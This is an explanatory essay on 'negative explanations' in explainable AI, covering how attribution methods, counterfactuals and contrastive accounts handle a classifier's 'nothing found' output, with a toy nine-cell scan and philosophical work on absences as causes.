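# Explaining why an AI system did not reach an outcome

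## What a negative explanation is and which question it answers

A negative explanation answers the question of why an AI system did not produce some result. For example, a hospital might run a program that sorts brain scans into "tumor" and "no tumor". When the program reports "no tumor" for a scan, the clinician may ask why. She may have expected the result and want grounds for relying on it, or she may be surprised because she thinks she can see something. In both situations, the output gives her nothing to examine. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) shows an example of the second situation, with a magnetic resonance image that a program classed as "no tumor" beside a copy on which a human annotator marked the tumor it had missed.

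When a program reports "tumor", an explanation tool can highlight the part of the image that led to that result. This is a positive explanation, which answers why a result did occur, and most explanation methods produce this kind. Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) write in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* that it is not clear what an explanation of the opposite result should be. A doctor might describe the marks of a tumor that a scan lacks, but existing tools cannot point to features outside the input. The same difficulty comes up outside medicine whenever someone asks about a negative outcome, which may be a result that a system did not produce (an approved application), an action it did not take (a vehicle's braking), or a class that means "nothing found".

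The explanation is about the program, not the patient. If the program outputs "no tumor" for a scan that does contain one, the true explanation is some fact about how the program handles the image, and that fact may make no medical sense. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a small change with no medical meaning may switch the output to "tumor", and its method is designed to expose such changes. Its tests covered every scan that the program classified as negative, rightly or wrongly, because a clinician who asks for an explanation does not yet know whether the result is correct.

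### The basic vocabulary

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. The features are the pieces of the input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text or an applicant's income. Researchers call a classifier a black box when they can feed it inputs and read its outputs but cannot follow what happens in between, either because the owner keeps its workings secret or because they are open but nobody can make sense of them. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) describes a deep neural network as a complex non-linear function whose coefficients were generated by an algorithm, which makes it hard to retrace how the layers interpret the pixels.

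Two kinds of explanation are common for black-box systems. An attribution scores each feature by how much it contributed to the output, and LIME and SHAP are well-known tools for computing these scores. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, as in "had the applicant earned 4,000 more a year, the system would have approved the loan". Unlike an attribution, which concerns the output the system gave, a counterfactual always involves an output it did not give, which is one reason people use counterfactuals when the question is negative.

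A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", where "this" is the fact, or what happened, and "that" is the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social-science publications on explanation and concluded that people's why-questions are generally contrastive, even when they mention only the event that happened. He also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of a possibly endless number and treat those as the explanation.

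Both findings are relevant to the clinician's question. Her fact is "no tumor" and her foil is "tumor", but that foil is vague because a tumor could have had many locations and shapes. A complete answer would have to cover all of them. Chockler and Halpern describe how an expert radiologist might instead point a colleague to the most suspicious regions and explain why the features there did not indicate a tumor. This in effect replaces the foil "a tumor somewhere" with "a tumor here, where you might have suspected one", which is specific enough to address.

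"Contrastive" describes the question, and "counterfactual" describes one form of answer. A contrastive question can also be answered without proposing a change, for instance by citing a rule that excludes the foil.

### The same words in different papers

"Negative explanation" is not a standard term, and the literature uses several others. Chockler and Halpern use "explanations of absence" for explanations of outputs such as "no tumor", and so does the 2025 paper on tumor diagnosis. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) classifies explanations by the question they answer, with "abductive" explanations (a term from logic, for a minimal set of conditions that suffices for the result) answering "Why?" and "contrastive" explanations answering "Why Not?".

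So "contrastive" covers only negative explanations in that paper, while for Miller it covers nearly every everyday explanation, including positive ones. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), an overview from Ericsson's research laboratory, groups "why not" with "what if" and treats "how can I get a better outcome?" separately. *Planning and Scheduling in Digital Health with Answer Set Programming* (2022) concerns a style of programming in which people write rules and a solver searches for solutions that satisfy them. There, the negative question is why a certain event "is not in the solution", and "contrastive" also covers comparisons between two similar inputs that led to different events. Because papers use these labels differently, it is safer to check which question each paper's explanations answer.

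### An absence to explain, and an absence as a reason

A second confusion, which does more damage than the vocabulary, is between an absence that needs explaining, as in "why no tumor?", and an absence that explains something else. For example, a handwritten 3 is a 3 partly because the strokes that would close it into an 8 are missing. The output here is positive, since the system recognized a digit, and only the reason is an absence.

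*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from photographs of dogs. A network that identifies a dog as an Irish setter can rely on the snout and feet it detects, and also on the absence of snouts that belong to other breeds. The paper compares this with clinical diagnosis, where a doctor may pay more attention to a symptom the patient does not have than to dozens of bodily processes that work normally.

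A result can also fail to occur because something is present. Hesse and colleagues cite a model of motion detection in the fruit fly, in which certain neurons become active when there is rightward motion and no leftward motion. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so this arrangement lets the fly distinguish a predator's approach from rightward motion alone. Anyone who asks why such a neuron stayed inactive in front of a predator is asking a negative question, and the answer is that leftward motion was present.

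| | The reason is something present | The reason is something absent |
|---|---|---|
| The result occurred | "Irish setter", because of the snout and feet in the picture | "3", because the strokes that would make it an 8 are missing |
| The result did not occur | The motion neuron stayed inactive, because there was leftward motion too | "No tumor", because no region looks like a tumor to the classifier |

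Only the bottom row contains negative explanations. The right-hand column covers absent features, which are things the input lacks and whose presence could have changed the output. Some of the best-known methods for finding absent features, those that look for "pertinent negatives", were developed using examples from the top right, such as handwritten digits. Success on those examples does not show that a method works in the bottom right, where the system may have found nothing.

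### Five kinds of negative question

The clinician's question is of the kind where the output itself means "nothing found". Chockler and Halpern contrast such outputs with positive labels, which describe what is in the image. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because people decide which class of a two-class classifier counts as negative, and nothing in the classifier's arithmetic marks that class. In their second case study, Kelly, Yaacov and their co-authors used photographs of skin lesions, where the classes are "malignant" and "benign". "Benign" is a negative result for the doctor, but a benign lesion is just as visible as a malignant one, so there is still something in the image to describe.

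Another kind of question arises when a system assigns a class other than the one someone expected. Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of her Irish setter and the classifier labels it "Sussex spaniel". If there were only two classes, "why this one?" and "why not the other?" would have the same fact and the same foil. With a hundred breeds, the foils differ, and the features that favour "spaniel" over all other breeds may not be the ones that decided between spaniel and setter. The owner cares only about the features that decided between those two.

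Systems that reason with explicit rules can fail to derive a conclusion. Čyras and colleagues describe a telecommunications network in which the delay between server and user must never exceed 25 milliseconds. When the delay is about to exceed that limit, a constraint solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions) looks for a new network configuration, but it may find none. A good explanation of why there is no solution identifies a set of constraints that cannot all hold together and suggests which one to loosen, such as the limit on the number of hops between network nodes. This doesn't require guessing at hidden workings, because the constraints are written out in full.

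When the system is an agent, the question is often about an action it did not take. "Why did the vehicle not brake?" resembles the owner's question about her setter, but it is about a particular moment. The vehicle also did not brake a minute earlier, and nobody asks about that. The questioner has in mind a moment when braking was both possible and called for, and an explanation that misses that moment does not answer the question.

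The remaining kind comes from researchers who look inside a neural network and ask why one of its units stayed inactive. Suppose a unit that usually responds to setters barely responds to a picture of a dog with setter-like fur. The cause may be a spaniel's snout in the picture, which lowers the unit's activation. Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence. A unit encodes the absence of a concept, for a given input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the unit's activation. An engineer who suspects that the classifier is biased might ask about a unit, though the clinician never would.

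### A scan with nine cells

Brain scans are too complicated for checking by hand whether an explanation is right. A toy version is more useful for that. Picture a scan with nine cells in a square, three rows of three, where each cell is either dark or bright. The classifier reports a finding if at least one cell is bright, and otherwise it reports "nothing found". Write x₁ to x₉ for the cells, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright. The whole classifier is then

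f(x₁, …, x₉) = 1 if at least one xᵢ = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The scan has nine dark cells, and someone wants to know why the classifier returned "nothing found" (the fact) rather than "a finding" (the foil). An explanation method could treat this classifier as a black box, but the reader knows the complete rule and can check the method's output against it.

The toy example is much simpler than a real scan. A real tumor is a pattern over many pixels, and one bright pixel is usually noise. Tumors are also more likely in some parts of the brain than in others, but all nine cells here count equally. And because no cell can be half suspicious, the example can't capture the radiologist's habit of discussing the most suspicious region. But if a method gives a poor answer even on the nine-cell scan, the complexity of medical images is not the cause.

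### What product designers reported in 2020

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) gives early evidence on whether anyone outside research feels the lack of negative explanations. (This is Sarah Miller, not the author of the 2018 survey.) The researchers interviewed 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different AI products. Beforehand, they had reviewed existing explanation methods, worked out which user questions each method could answer, and collected those questions in a "question bank" with nine categories. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, each practitioner typically picked a product, listed what its users asked about the AI, and then went through the question bank on cards. The researchers drew 607 relevant passages from the recordings and counted 170 user questions in them.

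Questions about a single decision often ranked at the top and came up for every product, typically after a surprising result. Liao and colleagues observed a "shared struggle" with these questions because the available tools could help answer "why" but not "why not". Several people who worked with text said that highlighting the keywords behind a prediction did not help when the prediction was wrong. A designer working on a product for clothing sales complained that LIME would identify the boot cut as the reason an item was not going to sell, "but would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

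LIME had in fact returned a reason for a negative outcome, but that reason did not address the foil, the alternative outcome she had in mind. Liao and colleagues remark that this alternative is often not available to the model, and they recommend interactive tools that let users state it. Their review matched attribution methods for single predictions with "why" questions only, and matched contrastive and counterfactual methods with both "why" and "why not". Contrastive and counterfactual methods were still fairly new and commercial products seldom used them, so limited adoption accounted for some of the gap.

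The study is small and can't show how common the problem was. All the practitioners worked for one company and spoke on behalf of users whom the researchers did not interview. The paper doesn't report how many of them described the struggle. The researchers had also put "why" and "why not" on the same card to save time, so the rankings don't measure the demand for negative explanations separately. The practitioners recalled only three user questions about what would happen, or what would have to change, under other conditions. Users apparently seldom ask for a counterfactual outright, even when one would answer their question.

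The interviews also describe the tools available at the time, and many more methods have appeared since. The complaint still applies, at least for images. Hesse and colleagues reported in 2026 that mainstream explanation methods, in their standard form, struggle to reveal concepts whose absence matters.

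## What standard methods return when nothing was found

People explaining a classifier's output often start with an attribution tool, and SHAP is among the most popular. It uses a method from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group earns together among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and divides among them the difference between the classifier's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline, a reference input that represents knowing nothing about the features. Each feature's share is its Shapley value.

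Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe the calculation in terms of joining orders. Start from the baseline and switch the features, one at a time, to the values they have in the actual input. Each switch changes the output by some amount, possibly zero, and the feature just switched gets that amount. Because the amount can depend on which features came earlier, the calculation runs through every possible order and takes the average:

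φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here n is the number of features, Pᵢ is the set of features that come before feature i in the order, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have baseline values. Nine cells can be ordered in 362,880 ways. With many more features, there are too many orders to evaluate, so SHAP samples them.

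### Shapley values on the nine-cell scan

In any one order, the changes add up to the actual output minus the baseline output. The nine scores must therefore have the same total, which makes most of the results easy to work out by hand.

When the baseline and the scan to be explained are both all dark, every switch goes from dark to dark, so nothing changes and all nine cells score 0. With the same baseline, if the scan to be explained has one bright cell, that cell scores 1 and the others score 0, which explains the finding well.

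The scores are all zero when the scan and the baseline are the same picture. They change if the baseline is instead made of many scans, in which each cell is bright with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The value v(S) is then the chance that at least one cell is bright, given the actual values of the cells in S. This chance is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 0.613, when S is empty, and 0 when S contains all nine dark cells. The scores for the all-dark scan must therefore add up to about −0.613, and because the classifier treats all cells alike, each cell gets a ninth of that, or about −0.068.

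If the centre cell is bright and the other eight are dark, the output is 1 once the centre has joined, whichever cells join later. If k dark cells joined before the centre, the output just before it joined was 1 − 0.9^(9−k), so the centre is credited with the remaining 0.9^(9−k). The average over k = 0 to 8 is about 0.613, which equals the baseline average only because there are nine cells and the probability is 0.1. That leaves about −0.028 for each dark cell.

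| Scan | Baseline | Score of the bright cell | Score of each dark cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bright cell | All dark | +1 | 0 |
| One bright cell | Each cell bright with probability 0.1 | +0.613 | −0.028 |
| One bright cell | All bright | 0 | 0 |
| All dark | All dark | (no bright cell) | 0 |
| All dark | Each cell bright with probability 0.1 | (no bright cell) | −0.068 |
| All dark | All bright | (no bright cell) | −0.111 |

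These scores are correct. The cells did count equally against a finding, and a score of −0.068 on each means that learning that a given cell is dark lowers the expected output by 0.068 on average. But a heat map of the scores would be nine squares in the same pale colour, which is little help to anyone who wants to know where to look.

The scores also depend heavily on the baseline. If each baseline cell is bright with probability 0.01, the score of every cell in the all-dark scan shrinks to about −0.010, for the same scan and classifier. The number of cells matters too. Suppose a scan has 10,000 cells, and bright cells are rare enough in the baseline that a finding still occurs 61 percent of the time. A single bright cell would still score about 0.65, but each cell of an all-dark scan would score about −0.00006.

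LIME, the other well-known attribution tool, fits a simple weighted sum to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. If altering a cell means darkening it, every altered copy of the all-dark scan is identical to the original, so there is no variation in the outputs for LIME to fit.

### The same scores for opposite rules

Suppose a stricter classifier reports a finding only if all nine cells are bright. Against the all-bright baseline, every cell of the all-dark scan scores −0.111, the same as under the original rule. The output drops from 1 to 0 when the last cell goes dark under the original rule, and when the first goes dark under the strict one. The scores match because each cell goes dark last in a ninth of the orders and first in a ninth. To get a finding, someone would have to brighten one cell under the original rule and all nine under the strict one, but the scores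 don't show this difference.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same point with three features that all have the value 1. The Shapley values for the system's decision are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 both when it depends on "A₁ or A₂" and when it depends on "A₁ and A₂". But the "or" decision changes only if both features change, while the "and" decision changes if either does.

Another of their calculations matters for any classifier that turns a numerical score into a yes or no. They built a scoring formula in which the feature A₃ has a Shapley value of 10, compared with 6 each for A₁ and A₂, yet A₃ never affects the decision because it raises the score only when the score is already past the threshold. They add that this is not a criticism of attribution methods, which researchers designed to explain a model's predictions, not the decisions that follow from them.

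Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, attribute part of the problem to giving each feature a single number. In their example, a person believes a creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. This belief could be described as depending wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on both, and no single pair of numbers captures it. A negative result on the nine-cell scan is the same sort of belief, with nine conditions instead of two.

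### Nine equally small changes

Counterfactual explanations look more promising for a negative result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them for people affected by automated decisions, with the European Union's data protection law in mind. Each explanation gives the values of certain variables that led the system to return score p, and other values that would have led it to return score p′ with everything else unchanged. Ideally the two sets of values differ as little as possible.

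To find them, one keeps the classifier f fixed and searches for a new input x′ close to the original input x:

find the x′ that minimizes, at the largest λ needed, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target output is y′, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The squared term penalizes missing the target. In practice, the search starts with a modest weight λ on that penalty and raises it until the output for x′ is close enough to y′.

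Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far the feature typically lies from its median, and adding up the results. Changing a feature that varies a lot in the data then adds less to the distance, and the search tends to alter only a few features. This method fails on the nine-cell scan. If most cells in the data are dark, the median absolute deviation is 0, and one can't divide by 0. Counting the changed cells is a reasonable substitute.

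A nine-cell scan has 512 possible patterns, and 511 of them contain at least one bright cell. Nine of those differ from the all-dark scan in a single cell, so nine counterfactuals tie for the smallest change. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result, so here chance would determine which cell appears in the explanation.

Ties and odd results can come from a badly chosen distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance-exam score and their race. They then looked for changes that would bring each prediction to exactly the average. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with an impossible grade-point average of −1.6. After they rescaled each variable by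 its spread, the counterfactual had a grade-point average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. A better distance would not break the nine-way tie, however, because the cells are interchangeable.

Each of the nine counterfactuals is true. For example, the classifier would have reported a finding if the centre cell had been bright. But a clinician who heard only that one might think the centre cell mattered more than the others. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual covers only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

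They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. All nine together would nearly reveal the rule but not settle it, because a classifier that reported a finding only when exactly one cell was bright would have the same nine nearest counterfactuals. A real tumor could also appear in far more than nine places and shapes.

### One bright cell is enough, nine dark cells are needed

Attribution and counterfactuals face the same logical asymmetry. One bright cell among the nine is enough for "a finding", but "nothing found" is guaranteed only when all nine are dark.

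The alternatives are just as lopsided. For any scan with a finding, however many bright cells it has, only the all-dark scan would have given the opposite output. Reaching it means darkening exactly the bright cells, so the smallest change is in the same place as the reason for the finding. For the all-dark scan, 511 scans would have given the opposite output, and the smallest changes are spread evenly over the picture, since brightening any single cell is enough.

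Everyday explanations of why something didn't happen also have no natural stopping point. The philosopher Germund Hesslow's standard example is a barn that burned down because someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay. People cite the cigarette rather than the oxygen in the air because oxygen is also present in barns that don't burn. But an explanation of why the barn next door did not burn could cite the absence of a dropped cigarette, a lightning strike, a spark from the wiring, or any number of other causes.

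The list can be shortened to "no cell is bright", which is a complete explanation on the nine-cell scan. Standard methods cannot return that statement, because an attribution method can only put a number on each cell and a counterfactual method can only produce an altered scan. On a medical scan, the equivalent statement, "no region looks like a tumor to the classifier", is also much less informative. It comes close to restating the classifier's output, whereas anyone can check whether a cell is bright without consulting the classifier.

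### A contrast needs a specific foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton wrote in 1990 that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. This rule, which he called the difference condition, keeps explanations short because they can leave out everything that P and Q would have had in common.

*Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) turns Lipton's condition into a formal definition and illustrates it with a toy classifier of small creatures. In its table, a bee has six legs, five eyes, a stinger and four wings, while a fly has six legs, five eyes, no stinger and two wings. The explanation for why the classifier output "bee" rather than "fly" is that the creature has a stinger and four wings. Its legs and eyes also contributed to the output "bee", but the explanation omits them because a fly has the same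 number of each.

The definition concerns pairs of values for the same set of variables X: the values x they actually had and the values y they would have needed. Such a pair is a contrastive cause of "this fact rather than that foil" if five conditions hold:

1. The actual values x are part of a cause of the fact, where a cause is, roughly, a smallest set of values whose change would have prevented the fact.
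2. The foil did not occur.
3. In some situation that did not occur but that the model allows, the values y would be part of a cause of the foil.
4. The two sets of values have nothing in common.
5. No larger set of variables satisfies the other conditions.

On the all-dark scan, with "a finding" as the foil, this definition returns nine pairs, one for each cell: the cell is dark, and it would have had to be bright. The pairs contain the same information as the nine counterfactuals. All of them meet the definition, but none of them excludes the foil on its own, as the bee's four wings exclude a fly. Even when the centre cell is dark, eight other cells could have produced a finding.

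The philosopher Temple had argued before Lipton that "why P rather than Q?" means the same as "why P and not Q?". Lipton answered that the contrastive question is easier, because one can answer it without knowing all the causes. Someone who knows only that the creature has four wings can still explain why it is a bee rather than a fly. Lipton's reply works when Q is a specific alternative to P. But when Q means only that P is false, as "something was found" means only that "nothing was found" is false, Temple seems to be right, because an adequate answer has to cover everything that kept the result negative.

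A more specific foil would help. If the classifier also reported where it found something, a clinician could ask why it did not report a finding in the centre. The definition would then return one pair: the centre is dark and would have had to be bright. This would settle the question only for that cell, and the actual classifier does not report locations. Miller notes that when a foil can't occur in the model, there is no difference to cite, and the explainer should just say that the foil is impossible.

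The foil can also come from a real case. Miller distinguishes "why P rather than Q?" from bi-factual questions, such as "why P this time, but Q that time?". Suppose the system reported a finding on last month's scan, which had a bright centre, but nothing on this month's, which is all dark. The scans differ only in the centre cell, so there is one answer to why the results differ, and no tie. Miller cites a study of intensive care clinicians, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms, whether or not the diagnosis had been the same. When he wrote, he knew of no work in AI that addressed bi-factual questions. He also observed that most methods for why-not questions produce a counterfactual without explicitly working out the difference between fact and foil.

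One drawback is that the explanation depends entirely on the case chosen for comparison. The same all-dark scan would get a different explanation if it were compared with another patient's scan in which the upper left cell was bright.

### What is present and what is absent

Counterfactuals come in different forms, and the difference matters for negative results. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) sets out nine properties one might want from a counterfactual method, proves which of them can hold together, and identifies two basic forms of counterfactual. A "necessary reason" is something present in the input whose absence would change the decision. A "sufficient reason" is something absent from the input whose presence would change it. "Sufficient" here means enough to overturn the decision, whereas logicians who study explanations often use it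 to mean enough to guarantee the decision the system made.

For the all-dark scan, the two forms give the same information, because a cell that is not dark must be bright. "The centre is dark" is a necessary reason and "the centre is bright" is a sufficient one, and there are nine of each, leaving aside larger combinations. The two forms no longer agree if cells can also be grey and the classifier still responds only to bright ones. Changing the centre from dark to another shade then doesn't guarantee a finding, because the new shade might be grey, and the same is true of any group of cells. The negative result therefore has no necessary reasons in the strict sense that Amgoud and Cooper use, while the nine sufficient reasons remain. A scan with one bright cell keeps its necessary reason, because changing that cell to either grey or dark removes the finding.

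So with even slightly richer features, nothing in the scan can serve as a guaranteed reason for the negative result, and an explanation has to refer to something that isn't there. Amgoud and Cooper prove more generally that no method can always return a reason while using only what the input contains and guaranteeing that any change to that reason would change the decision. Their example is a classifier that picks an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. When the day is freezing and the friend likes reading, it picks the cinema, but no part of that input is a necessary reason for the choice.

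They also separate sufficient reasons by strength. A "sceptical" reason changes the decision whatever the other features are, as a bright cell does on the nine-cell scan. A "credulous" reason changes it only in combination with particular values of other features. For example, if the friend liked skiing, the classifier would pick the mountains on the freezing day but the cinema on a mild day. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce credulous sufficient reasons. These methods name absent features, as an explanation of a negative result should, but the reader learns only that adding the feature to this particular input would have changed the output.

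Amgoud and Cooper suggest that people would generally prefer necessary reasons when they exist, because these are shorter and fewer. They base this on earlier psychological research and did not test it on people. The preference may not matter much for negative results if these often have no necessary reasons.

### Small changes that mean nothing

On images, the search for a small change has a further problem, because it can return an adversarial example, an input that a neural network confidently misclassifies after a change so slight that a person barely notices it. Researchers have studied these examples since 2014. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that searching for an adversarial example and searching for a counterfactual are the same mathematical problem: find the x′ closest to x that the classifier puts in a different class. Wachter and colleagues had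 already conceded that the adversarial change is "a counterfactual by a different name".

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why a counterfactual counts as an explanation and an adversarial example counts as a fault. First, work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many pixels. Second, the altered images lay slightly outside the range of real images, so they did not represent a possible world. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable as explanations for images.

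Browne and Swift reject both answers. Other researchers changed only one pixel and still got most images misclassified, so changing few features doesn't prevent a counterfactual from being adversarial. Adversarial images can also still work after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, which makes it odd to call them impossible. Browne and Swift argue that the difference is in what the features mean. People understand income and age and can argue about them, but not about the redness of one pixel. They think it is more promising to find units inside the network that correspond to human concepts and state counterfactuals in terms of those.

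Their diagnosis is convincing for pixels, but a usable counterfactual has to both concern something people understand and describe a case that could exist. A grade-point average is meaningful, and the search still returned −1.6.

This problem is especially likely with negative results. A search that starts from a "tumor" image can at least alter the region where something is visible, but one that starts from a "no tumor" image has to add something. The formula favours the smallest addition that changes the class, whether or not it looks like a tumor. If a faint speckle is enough, an engineer would want to know that about the classifier, but it would be of little use to a clinician who asked why there was no tumor.

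This difficulty is not visible in the nine-cell scan, because its classifier tests for a single bright cell. Changing one cell is therefore both the smallest change and a meaningful one.

### The refused loan

The scan is arguably an unfavourable example for counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues begin with a refused loan. The applicant's annual income was £30,000, and the lender would have offered the loan if it had been £45,000. That is a negative outcome, and the explanation seems to answer most of what the applicant would ask. It uses a feature she understands and a foil she obviously has in mind. She can check whether the lender recorded her income correctly and, if it did, aim for £45,000.

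The counterfactual method also does better than attribution. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the Shapley values for a credit applicant whose loan size added roughly 2.5 percent to his estimated probability of default. He cannot tell from that number whether a smaller loan would have been approved. Their counterfactual method lists three separate reasons for the refusal: his loan amount was above average, his annual income was below average, and the two figures for his credit score were below average. Setting any one of these to the average would have changed the decision.

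The loan example works because failing one requirement is enough for refusal. A lender might require a minimum income, no missed payments, and two years in the same job. Refusal is then logically like "a finding", even though everyone would call it the negative outcome. If an applicant fails only on income, the smallest change that would get her approved is a change to her income, which is also the reason she was refused. If the lender instead approved anyone who met at least one of nine conditions, a refused applicant would be in the same position as the all-dark scan. She would have failed all nine, and nine different changes would each have been enough for approval.

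Even in the favourable cases, the explanation may be of limited use. Fernández-Loría and colleagues mention a patient who is warned of a high risk of heart attack and learns that the system would not have issued the warning if he were not male. Their method lets the developer set a penalty for changing each feature, so that it first searches for changes a person could make.

The same researchers say where their approach stops being useful. They define an explanation as a smallest set of features whose evidence, if removed, would change the decision. Removing evidence means replacing each feature's value with an ordinary one. This suits decisions that a system makes because of something in the data. For example, a bank's fraud detector flags a card payment because it took place abroad, or because the money went to a casino when the cardholder never gambles. Most payments aren't flagged, and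 they contain no evidence to remove. The researchers write that the explanation for these usually amounts to "because there was not enough evidence to make a non-default decision", so they concentrate on non-default decisions. Their definition returns no explanation for the all-dark scan if dark is the ordinary value, because darkening dark cells changes nothing.

The features in the fraud example are as easy to understand as those in the loan example. A customer whose stolen card kept working could be told that the system would have flagged the payment if it had come from another country, gone to a casino, or been ten times larger. Even if all of this is true, she still would not know why the actual payment looked normal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note one exception. If the payment came from abroad but the cardholder had recently told the bank about a trip, that notice cancels the suspicion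 and can serve as the reason the system did not flag the payment.

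## Deciding which absences count as reasons

The bank that failed to flag a stolen card could give endless reasons, such as that the payment did not follow forty others in the same minute. Any missing trigger for an alert is a true part of the explanation, so whoever explains the outcome has to choose which ones to include.

Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, named this difficulty the many absences problem. In their main example, Clover leaves the milk out of the fridge and it goes off. People accept that it went off because Clover did not put it back, but not because the Queen did not put it back, or because no trained rhesus monkey was there to do it. The milk would have stayed fresh if any of them had put it back, so asking whether the outcome would have been different does not distinguish Clover's omission from the other two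 absences.

The milk going off is an event explained by an absence. The same problem arises when the outcome itself is negative. Beebee (2004) describes a geranium that survives a London winter because there is no frost. It would also have died if a hungry, geranium-eating koala had turned up, but nobody cites the koala's absence as a reason it survived. Likewise, any one of nine changes would have produced a finding in the all-dark scan.

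### Whether an absence can cause anything

Some philosophers, including Beebee, deny that absences cause things. Beebee takes causation to be a relation between events. Suppose Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids, then stops, and they die. On Beebee's view, there is no event of Flora's not watering them, so her not watering them can't have caused their death.

Her opponents find this hard to believe. David Lewis thought nobody could seriously deny that the void, which is the absence of everything, is deadly. Hugh Mellor held that causation connects facts, and it is a fact that Flora did not water the orchids.

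Beebee replies that her opponents' view also conflicts with common sense. If Flora's failure to water the orchids caused their death because watering would have saved them, then so did the same failure by every other neighbour, and by strangers on the other side of the world. Beebee has to deny the common-sense judgement that Flora's failure was a cause, but her opponents have to deny the common-sense judgement that the strangers' failures were irrelevant.

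One way to narrow the definition is to count an omission as a cause when it is abnormal, as the legal theorists Hart and Honoré suggested. This fits Flora, who normally does the watering. Beebee agrees with another legal scholar, Stapleton, that this test misses some cases. If a man ignores his dog's eye disease and the dog goes blind, people blame his neglect even if he has always neglected the dog, because he had a duty to care for it. The relevant norm can also depend on what someone could have known. A drug company's failure to warn of a side effect seems to be a cause only if the company could have foreseen the side effect.

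Beebee thinks that people generally cite an absence as a cause when it is "abnormal or in breach of some norm". She denies that this test captures causation itself, because whether one thing causes another should not depend on anybody's morals or standards of care. She also considers counting an absence only when the missing event could easily have happened, but finds no principled place to draw the line.

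Her own solution separates causing from explaining. She denies that Flora's failure caused the orchids' death, but accepts that the orchids died because Flora failed to water them, since this explanation conveys what would have happened if she had watered them. "The orchids died because you failed to water them" is also true, but it is usually a bad explanation because the person asking normally wants to know who is to blame.

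For someone explaining a classifier, it matters little who is right about causation, because a dark cell in the nine-cell scan has the value 0, and the classifier computes with that 0 just as it computes with a 1. Both sides also agree that the facts about what depends on what leave far too many candidates, and that something about the person asking has to narrow the list.

### Near misses

Lavelle and colleagues think that Beebee and Lewis still count too many absences as explanations. Lewis accepted that the absence of nerve gas in the room is keeping us alive, and said that we rarely mention it because it is irrelevant or too obvious. Lavelle and colleagues reply that the claim is usually not even true as an explanation. "Why are we staying alive?" has no definite foil, because there are so many ways to die, and the absence of nerve gas can't be an answer until somebody supplies a foil.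 If people next door are dying of nerve gas and the question is why we are not, its absence is the right answer (unless we are immune).

They amend Lipton's difference condition to allow such answers, since his original version seems to cover only causes that are present. In their version, an explanation cites a difference between how the fact came about and how the foil did or would have come about, and that difference can be something missing in the fact's case.

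They also describe a test for a proposed absence, which is to supply the missing thing, keep everything else the same, and see whether the foil results. In their example, Daisy's housekeeper admits that he did not water her plant but points out that it had a fungal disease and would have died anyway. One can usually only imagine doing this test on a plant, but anyone who can run a classifier can brighten a cell and look at the output. The test rules out false reasons, but all nine dark cells pass it, so it cannot be used to choose among true ones.

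Their most useful case for negative results is a meteor that comes within a few degrees of a path that would have killed us and then burns up. They hold that the absence of an impact then explains why we are still alive, even if nobody noticed the meteor. This is much as a radiologist discusses the most suspicious region of a clear scan because the result came nearest to being different there. But judging what came nearest requires some measure of distance, and Beebee's complaint about drawing the line applies again.

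### How people understand a stated omission

Besides philosophers' intuitions, there is experimental evidence about ordinary reasoning. In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Khemlani, Bello and colleagues (2021) ran three online experiments on how people mentally represent a claim such as "not doing his homework caused him to fail". They compared three theories. In the first, people imagine forces pushing towards or away from a result. In the second, they imagine the omission together with a contrasting case in which the missing event happens. In the third, which Khemlani and some of his co-authors had proposed in 2018, people start with one possibility, here that he does no homework and fails, and work out others only if they make the effort.

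In the first experiment, 50 people read 12 statements about invented spells and diseases, such as "Not casting allimon caused Peter to have kandersa disease". Half were about casting a spell and half about not casting one. Participants were then asked either whether the cause occurred before the effect or whether the effect occurred before the cause. They answered "yes" 64 percent of the time to the first question and 8 percent to the second. Responses did not differ reliably between omissions and ordinary causes.

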